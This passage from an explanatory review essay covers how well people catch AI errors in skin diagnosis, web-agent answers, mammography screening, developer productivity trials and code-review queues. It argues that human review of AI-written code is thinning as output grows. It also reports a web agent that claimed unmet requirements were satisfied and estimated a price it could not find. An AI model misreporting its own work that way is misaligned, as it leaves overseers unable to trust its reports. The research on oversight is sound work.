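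Because the AI was usually right, the written explanations still produced the best overall result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the confidence score alone. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanations would give better results than the confidence score whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A company that chose its display by average accuracy would therefore choose the one with which people miss the most AI errors. That could be a bad choice where one kind of error, such as a missed melanoma, is much worse than the other.

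The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a picture without a list of choices. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI help and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Xu explains in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

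The explanation makes sense, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Physicians who are right about one time in nine have very little accuracy to lose when the AI is wrong. The study also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found more "deferential" people among the students. But it classified people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, which would include a student who ignored the AI completely but couldn't identify those diseases. Qazi's physicians had far more accuracy to lose, and their accuracy fell considerably.

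Written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the AI's bare answer did. Accuracy rose 17.7 points with explanations and 25.8 without them, though the difference could be chance. But the explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. This could help in a workflow that relies on doctors to ask for a second opinion when they are unsure.

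Spitzer and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result. Physicians did 7.2 percentage points better when a language model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only its answer. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Physicians did 9.7 points worse with a list of alternative diagnoses than with step-by-step reasoning, so the form of the explanation seems to matter.

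The source of the explanation may matter too. In the skin experiments, an image classifier made the diagnosis and a separate language model wrote a justification for it, under instructions that may have encouraged a confident tone. Such a justification is closer to advocacy than to a record of how the system reached its answer. If a model instead gives the steps behind its own diagnosis, a physician may be able to find the wrong one. No experiment has compared the two kinds of explanation on the same cases.

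### Clearer records of an agent's work

Explaining an agent's work means explaining a long series of actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used real errors instead of planted ones, choosing finished tasks for which they knew whether the web agent's answer was right. They based their display of requirements and assumptions, described earlier, on a preliminary study in which 12 people tried three ways of summarising the agent's work.

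Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short account linked to screenshots, and 65% when shown a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked sensible. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website and compared the right prices without showing that it misread one of them.

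The final display combined the list with the full record of the agent's actions. Accuracy rose from 73% with the original display to 77% with the final one, and the published averages imply that the whole gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original. People accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch errors.

The ticks on the list may help explain why people became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The researchers prepared the list by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Anyone who checked the list was therefore rereading the agent's claims.

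Noticing a problem didn't guarantee a right answer either. In the group's first study, 12 people used the agent to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with day tickets, and ten got a wrong result. In six of those cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none reached the correct total.

### Which remedies helped

The largest improvement came in the programming experiment. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More than 90% of the programmers added extra checks in each round, with no increase in the second, but more of the second-round checks exposed the defect, and the programmers recognised it more often.

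That agrees with the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, in which pairs seemed to do better when people learned the right answers. But every programmer saw the results, so practice alone might explain the gain. One participant said failing a task made them suspect the questions might contain a trap. Someone who learns to expect traps has partly learned how the experiment works, and might not check an ordinary agent any better a month later.

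Xu and colleagues recommend the popular proposal of asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In their experiments, the share of people who were never right when the AI was wrong tended to be higher if the AI's answer came first. Among physicians who read written explanations, it was 19 percentage points higher. Yet the order made no difference to final accuracy in either group, and doctors who answered first had no clear advantage in the trial by Everett and colleagues, which planted no errors. Committing first probably leads people to keep some correct answers when the AI is wrong, but also some wrong answers when the AI is right, so it is a better remedy where the AI's errors do serious harm than where the person's do.

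General warnings have done little so far. The programmers knew that passing the checks didn't prove the code correct, and most still missed the silent defects. Qazi's physicians had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its faults. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the course helped, but the physicians were clearly still vulnerable to AI errors. In a 2026 follow-up trial of 72 physicians, Qazi's group tested warning cues shown alongside the advice. A cue tied to a particular answer has a better chance of working than a general warning because the doctor can see where to spend time, but its value depends on how often it appears beside wrong answers.

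### What an hour of planted errors leaves out

Errors were frequent in all of these experiments. A third of the programming tasks had a silent defect, four of 18 patient messages were flawed, and the skin classifier was wrong for two of every 12 judgments by lay people. An account manager's agent might make a mistake in only one report in 50. If people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, the experiments overstate how well reviewers would do with a more reliable agent.

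Other features of these experiments, by contrast, tend to make reviewers miss more errors than they would at work. A mistake in an experiment harms nobody, and one programmer admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Participants also lacked context they would have had in their jobs. The physicians in the skin study saw a picture without the patient's age or history, and nobody in these studies had years of dealing with the same client. An account manager might notice a wrong sales total because the client's shop never sells that much in February.

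The sessions were also too short to show complacency building up. The physicians in Qazi's study worked for 75 minutes, and the people judging the web agent's answers worked for about an hour. These results don't show how a reviewer behaves after six months of nearly faultless drafts, or how long someone stays careful after missing a serious error.

Unlike the skin experiments, the studies of patient messages and of silent defects also did not measure how well people work without AI. They show that many AI errors remain after human review, but not whether the finished work contains more errors than people would have made by themselves. The researchers decided how many drafts each person would review, so the experiments can't show whether people with a full day's work would accept more errors to get more done.

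## Randomised trials in real work

Trials in working clinics and software projects avoid many of the artificial conditions of laboratory experiments. Choosing at random which cases get the AI also lets researchers separate its effect from differences between the cases. Two large randomised trials, one in breast screening and one in software, had opposite results.

### One reader instead of two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, a breast X-ray. Traditionally, two radiologists read each one. The work is repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the similar German programme, describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

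In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the images with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the images went to a single reader.

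The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
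| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include cancers that screening missed and cancers that grew later.

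Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% less reading. The reduction in reading follows almost directly from how the images were routed. If 90% of images get one reading and 10% get two, the average falls 45%, from 2 readings to 1.1.

### What "non-inferior" means

The trial mainly tested whether fewer readers would miss more cancers. Under its protocol, the AI arrangement would count as "non-inferior" if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than with two radiologists. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI arrangement met this criterion.

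A health service that copies the arrangement can therefore be fairly confident that interval cancers won't rise by more than about a fifth, but it can't conclude that they will fall. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93, though that difference could easily be chance. The same data would not have met a stricter margin of 15%.

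The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Based on the published rates, the AI group had about 75 more screen-detected cancers and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm or needed treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

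### Why the routing works

A radiologist still reads every image, so one person has a chance to see a cancer that the software scored low. Under the advertising agency's escalation rule, by contrast, a report with a silent defect would go straight to the client.

The routing also gives the second reader the images where a second opinion is most likely to matter. Cancer is more common among these high-scoring images, so readers should also miss a smaller share of cancers there, as in the visual-search experiments.

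Finally, two years of follow-up revealed cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed, so the researchers could count these errors instead of relying on the radiologists' confidence. Few other workplaces have such a systematic way to find missed errors.

These are reasons to expect the design to work, but the trial didn't test them separately. It shows that AI can replace most second readings. It doesn't show how much the remaining radiologist adds, because it had no group in which the software read alone.

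### Other screening programmes

Other programmes have reported similar gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while the amount of reading fell by a third. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used both methods on the same women. One radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

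The wider evidence is stronger for AI matching the detection rate of double reading than for AI raising it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found almost the same detection rate with AI as with double reading (a ratio of 1.01). Many of the studies were retrospective and may understate the benefit, because nobody followed up the women whom only the AI would have recalled. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown increased detection, and calls for the trial to be repeated in a second health system.

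A Spanish study, AITIC, went further than MASAI by leaving low-risk images without any human reader. The abstract on cancer.fr (2026) reports 63.6% less work for radiologists and a rise in cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the study also recalled more women for further tests (5.5% compared with 4.8%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*), and the recall rate failed its non-inferiority test. The detection rate also leaves out any cancers in the images that nobody read, which only follow-up can reveal.

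People can also discard what the AI contributes. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a retrospective study of 50,000 women at two British centres, with AI in place of the second reader. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, other readers decided. They removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed its warnings about some women whose cancers were found later, so in those cases human judgment was the limit.

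The routing itself needs supervision because it depends on the threshold the software uses to separate low from high risk. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites, its scores no longer fitted the threshold set on earlier images, and the researchers had to recalibrate it.

AI that helps a doctor look also did well in colonoscopy trials. According to Sánchez, software that pointed out possible growths during the examination helped doctors find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer, in more patients. The share of patients in whom doctors found one rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

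### How much time does less reading save?

Cutting reading by almost half frees only a small part of a radiologist's week. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend 9% of their time reading screening images. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5% of their time.

Extra recalls could use up that time. Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute for reading an image and an hour for examining a woman who is recalled. Removing one reading per woman therefore saves enough time for at most one extra recall per 60 women, a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the recall rate. If Norway's rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than the AI saved. In MASAI's interim analysis, the rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, so by this measure most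 of the saving would remain.

### Experienced developers with early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the contrary result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Sixteen programmers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real issues, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

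Across 246 issues, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 issues to find out where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. But they had to write prompts, wait for answers (4% of their time) and review or clean up the output (9%), and they were idle somewhat more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand.

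The tools also lacked memory of a project's context. One developer explained that the model had no information about the data the code would have to handle, so it couldn't identify a particular line that had to stay for compatibility with older versions. Such knowledge is hard to put in a prompt because people may not think of it until they see the mistake.

The slowdown seemed larger on the kinds of task developers knew best. On unfamiliar tasks, AI could supply knowledge the developer lacked. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when code changes, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues treat these patterns as suggestive because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

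Other trials of programmers had found gains. Becker and colleagues cite field experiments by Cui and colleagues in which developers with AI completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that are reviewed before they join a project. They object that AI may lead people to split the same work into more pull requests. METR avoided this problem in its trial by defining each issue before the coin flip. But METR also chose people with an unusual amount of knowledge that the tools lacked, so the result is weak evidence about newcomers or new projects.

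### One data set, several slowdowns

The 19% also depends on the method of analysis. Lijo, whose model of checking appeared earlier, reanalysed METR's public data and got four figures:

| Question | Adjusted for difficulty | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer did a typical issue take? | 19% | 23% |
| How many more hours did the work take in total? | 24% | 34% |

The adjustment matters because random assignment happened to give the AI group harder issues. Before the assignment, developers had expected these issues to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The adjusted figures are therefore more informative, but whether to use 19% or 24% depends on the question, and a manager who pays for developers' hours would want the 24% figure.

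The evidence for any slowdown is also weaker than the headline suggests. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, which excludes zero. Lijo's interval, calculated with a method designed for small groups, is nearly the same, but it runs from just below zero to 42%, so it doesn't rule out no effect.

### What METR has found since

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so both include zero.

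METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. People who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

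The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting some important or daunting tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. The developer found the models much more capable just months later. The 19% slowdown is best treated as a historical result about early-2025 tools.

Surveys that ask people how much time they save avoid the recruitment problem, but respondents may again misjudge the savings. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median reported gain in speed was threefold. METR doubts the size of the reported gains. Its staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

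METR is now considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and designs in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it might put off even more of those who rely on AI.

### Approving the AI's work afterwards

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement that MASAI and the METR trial did not, in which the AI completes a case and a professional approves it later, as the account manager does. The Google study used a version of AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text. This version took the patient's history but was not supposed to give personal medical advice. It then drafted notes, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician could edit all of these before deciding whether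 to send the message.

The patients were actors playing 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians didn't know whether a person or the AI had prepared each case.

After review, the AI's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, so the comparison probably understates their ability. Reviewing one of the AI's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text took in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could handle at most 1.7 times as many patients.

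But the physicians' edits improved the quality of the AI's diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Their edits to the other groups' cases improved the diagnosis more often, in 17% to 20% of scenarios. The physicians didn't know who had written what, so deference to machines can't explain the difference. The AI's diagnoses may simply have left less to correct.

Approval may still be useful, since sixty cases are too few to show whether a physician would catch a rare but dangerous mistake, and diagnosis is only part of the work. But it should be tested as a separate skill, because independent physicians rated the overseers' decisions favourably in only half of the AI's cases. When they didn't, the usual reason was that they thought the notes had been badly edited.

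In a later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients talked to AMIE before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety. The supervisor added a remark three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

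The study had no comparison group, and the patients' own clinicians still made the decisions. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' as similar in quality, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had only the conversation, while the clinicians also saw the patient. This is some evidence that the clinicians supplied context or judgment the AI lacked.

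The study also shows that a planned human step may not happen. The clinic sent each clinician the conversation and a summary, yet 16 of the 60 who answered the survey question had no chance to read either before the visit. Live supervision was more dependable, but it occupied a physician for the whole conversation. Neither AMIE study tests whether approval after the fact is safe for real patients.

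### What separates the successes from the failures

In MASAI, the AI removed a step that a second person would have done, and left the first radiologist's job almost unchanged. In the METR trial, the AI added prompting, waiting and reviewing to a job the developer already knew how to do. The radiologist also had the main evidence on the screen, whereas the developers had to explain their projects to the tool or fix its mistakes. The account manager's situation is between these two, because the agent compiles the report but the manager still has to tell it about any of the client's wishes that aren't written down.

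This explanation fits the results, but two trials can't prove it. They tested different kinds of AI in different jobs and measured different things. MASAI's 44% covers only reading, while METR timed the whole task, including corrections after review. The AI tools would have looked better if METR had counted only the time spent writing code.

Both trials also report averages, which can hide large differences. Each METR issue was done only once, so nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition. Lijo calculates that the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. For the later experiment, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The last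 figure is probably too high, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate.

In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity held across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. An average over many months can also hide what happens on busy days, when cases arrive faster than people can read them.

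## Records of review queues in software and publishing

Software projects log every proposed change and the time of each review step. These records cover far more work than any trial, and they show what happens on busy days, which a trial's average can hide. But nobody assigned the AI tools at random, and the largest datasets belong to companies that sell ways to speed up review.

### What the timestamps measure

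A developer or an AI agent writes a change on a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, then opens a pull request to add it to the shared version, the main branch. Automated checks build and test the code. A reviewer reads the change and asks for corrections or approves it. Once the reviewer approves it, someone merges it.

A project's history records when the author opened a pull request, when the first review comment or decision came, and when the pull request was approved and merged. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) calls the time from opening to the start of review "pickup time" and the time from there to the merge "review time". Pickup time is mostly waiting. Review time includes the reviewer's reading, the author's corrections, further waits for the reviewer to come back, and nights and weekends.

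None of these timestamps shows when a person started to read. If a reviewer studies a change for an hour and approves it without comment, only the approval is recorded, and the hour counts as waiting. Bots cause the opposite error, because an automatic comment within seconds makes it look as if nobody waited. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, avoided this second error by counting review as starting with the first response from a person other than the author. Automated accounts had produced about 38% of the company's review entries.

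### Figures from three vendors

LinearB sells tools that measure and automate software development, including an AI code reviewer. Its report covers 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams in 42 countries.

| Who wrote the pull request | Lines changed | Wait for a reviewer | Start of review to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | 293 | 17.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| A person with AI help | 408 | 8.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
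| A person without AI | 157 | 3.4 hours | 4.2 hours |

By LinearB's calculation, agents' pull requests waited 5.3 times as long for a reviewer as those that people wrote without AI, but took only about 1.5 times as long once a review had started. These ratios compare 75th percentiles, the times below which three-quarters of pull requests fell. Teams merged 32.7% of the agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of those that people wrote.

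Pull requests that people wrote with AI help were the largest, yet they got through review fastest. Reviewers may have skimmed them, and one engineering leader in LinearB's survey complained of "rubber stamping". Developers who use AI may also answer reviewers' comments faster.

Faros, which sells analysis of how engineering teams use AI, reports in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that teams with AI coding assistants merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. These widely quoted figures are based on data from over 10,000 developers. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* dates the findings to July 2025 and adds that the organisations' overall delivery did not improve.

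The company's newer results look different. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) compares periods of low and high AI use within the same organisations, across 22,000 developers. Merges rose by only 16.2%, while pull requests grew 51% larger and the median review time rose about fivefold. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that the median wait for a first review rose by 157% and the median time in review by 442%.

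In LinearB's data the extra delay comes mainly before the review starts, and in Faros's mainly afterwards. LinearB compares different kinds of pull request, whereas Faros compares organisations with their own past. An overloaded reviewer is slow to return to everybody's work, and that delay would show up in Faros's comparison but much less in LinearB's.

CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) examined 28 million workflows (automated builds and tests) run on the company's service in September 2025. The median team ran 15% more workflows on feature branches than a year earlier and 7% fewer on the main branch. CircleCI concluded that teams were writing more code but had trouble reviewing and integrating it.

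However, the figures count workflow runs, not human reviews. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that running a workflow is not the same as releasing software or delivering a feature. A team that merged fewer but larger changes would run fewer workflows on its main branch while adding just as much code. Only 70.8% of main-branch workflows succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years, so faulty code may have slowed teams as much as a shortage of reviewers. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) found that the success rate had recovered to 76.7% and that main-branch activity was level with a year earlier.

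### What public repositories show

Academic researchers have mostly used public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) describes these researchers' main source, the AIDev dataset, which contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. Detailed records of reviews and comments exist for 33,596 of them.

These studies also find that projects accept agents' work less often than human work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison within the same authors and projects, in which pull requests made with Claude Code were still less likely to be merged than human ones. Contributors' unfamiliarity with the projects therefore doesn't explain the whole gap.

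Acceptance rates depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), popular projects had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or 61%. That is almost twice LinearB's rate, but the 61% excludes pull requests that are still open. LinearB counts any pull request not merged within 30 days as not accepted, so ignored pull requests lower its rate.

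The same problem affects estimates of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests and reviews only by other agents for a further 23%. People had recorded a review on the remaining 16%. Yet only 11% of the 11,048 closed pull requests in the other study had no human comment. The two samples differ, and people can comment on a pull request without filing a formal review, or read it without leaving any record.

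Another study, *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), uses the number of comments and the time to merge as proxies for review effort. Neither measures how long anyone spent reading.

More encouragingly, human review of agents' code has become more common over time. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full histories of a sample of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for human work. People seem to have begun treating agents' code as they treat other people's.

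But the reviewer was often the person who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues found that nobody else had examined 40% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Independent review is less common for agents' work than for people's if that person counts as the author, but more common if they count as a reviewer. Similarly, when the account manager at the advertising agency briefs the agent and then approves its report, nobody else has checked the work.

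Agents' pull requests merged several times faster than human ones in these public projects, the opposite of the long waits in LinearB's data. They may also have merged faster because someone who has just asked an agent for a change is usually ready to look at it.

### Longer queues, then thinner review

He and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of reviewers running short of attention, because they followed one company before and after its output grew. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

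By the end, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, that works out roughly as follows:

| Human review | Early 2025 | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
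| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approving roughly twice as many without comment. The most natural explanation is that reviewers had limited time for detailed work, and most of the additional changes received a quick approval or no human review. However, a reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

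The queue lengthened at first. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge, and this threshold later fell. Among merged pull requests that received a human comment, the threshold rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review and that reviewers did not get faster.

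A manager who watched only the overall figure would have thought the bottleneck was gone. The queueing formula predicts that delays climb steeply as reviewers approach full capacity, but only if every job must pass through them. The company avoided the worst delays by letting AI reviewers and automatic approvals handle more of the work. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

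The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not rule out defects that nobody has noticed yet. If most changes were sound anyway, the effect of reading fewer of them would also take a long time to show up in these figures.

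Faros reports a much worse result across its customers, with incidents per pull request rising by 243% between periods of low and high AI use. This is a correlation, and other things may have changed at the same time. Velosa's *acceleration whiplash* also cites the Faros report for a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without review. If that is a count, the unreviewed share would have grown by only about an eighth, because total merges rose by 16.2%.

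### Other reasons agents' work waits

Pull requests can wait a long time for reasons other than reviewers' lack of time, such as their size. Agents' pull requests are larger, and LinearB's comparison does not adjust for this. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first review and then took about 20% longer to merge. Both delays are much smaller than LinearB's factor of 5.3.

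Ownership probably explains part of the remaining difference. At that company, each change had a developer who wanted it merged. LinearB suggests that many agent pull requests have no such person, so nobody reminds the reviewer or answers questions. It also notes that companies often give agents minor, low-priority tasks. A sensible reviewer would leave these until last, although the order matters only because the reviewer's time is limited.

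Some agent work would fail however much time reviewers had. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which researchers labelled rejected agent pull requests by hand. Reviewers had abandoned many of them, and more reviewing time might have helped those. Others failed the automated tests or duplicated existing work, and more time would not have helped the duplicates.

In LinearB's data, the acceptance rate for the agent Devin began climbing towards the human rate in April 2025, while the rate for GitHub's Copilot began to fall in May. If reviewers' hours were the only limit, the two rates should have moved together, so the quality of the work, the kinds of job each agent got and reviewers' trust must matter too.

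Reviewers may also put off work they dislike. Engineering leaders told LinearB that their staff hesitate to open AI-written pull requests because these take more mental effort and may hide subtle errors. Timestamps are the same whether a reviewer is busy or reluctant, but the remedies differ. Hiring a second reviewer helps if the first is busy, while a reluctant reviewer needs smaller changes, a clear explanation and a person who can answer questions. To find out which is causing the delay, a company could hide who or what wrote a random sample of changes and see whether the wait shrank.

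The vendors have a commercial reason to prefer the bottleneck explanation. LinearB sells automated routing and approval of pull requests, and CircleCI ends its report by offering "autonomous validation" as the solution to the problem it describes. Their measurements may still be accurate, but the single-company study is stronger evidence of a shortage of human attention because its researchers did not work for the company. That company was unusually keen on AI, so others may reach the same limit later or handle it differently.

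### Code review inside AI laboratories

AI companies let AI write more of their software than most companies do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated Claude's share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

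Anthropic cautions that the amount of code overstates the gain in productivity, but that amount determines how much reviewers have to read. An engineer who spent one hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' changes would need eight hours a day to read the same share of them at the same speed. Unless people now read much faster or do little besides reviewing, they can't be giving most of this code the attention they once did.

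Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. In the same article, the company says this has begun and calls its own human code review "a new bottleneck". It cites Amdahl's law, the rule behind Lijo's ceiling on speed.

Anthropic responded much like the firm that He and colleagues studied. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which launched an AI reviewer as a product, acknowledges that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". After the company began using the tool on its own code, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The 54% includes comments by the AI, so it doesn't show that people were reading more. A person still has to approve each change, but approval can take seconds.

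A researcher at another laboratory describes a similar shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One researcher's habits are weak evidence about a whole company, but the paper's analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that output had grown while human review comments per line of code had fallen.

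That measure would fall if AI used more lines to do the same job, even if people read as much as before. The fall would still be a concern, because somebody has to understand those lines when they fail. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of a laboratory's work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody can, any release that depends on the work would have to wait. Such audits would test whether people understood what they approved, which timestamps can't show.

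### A limit on scientific papers

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, faces a similar problem. Its moderators screen submissions for whether they belong there, but don't check the results as a journal's referees would. AI can help authors produce papers much faster, while the number of people qualified to screen them grows slowly.

The software company had let its queue lengthen and then reduced human review. A preprint server could instead limit submissions, for example to two papers per person each month. In principle this would protect the moderators' time without lowering screening standards, but it would treat a careful researcher with three finished papers the same as someone who generates three in an afternoon.

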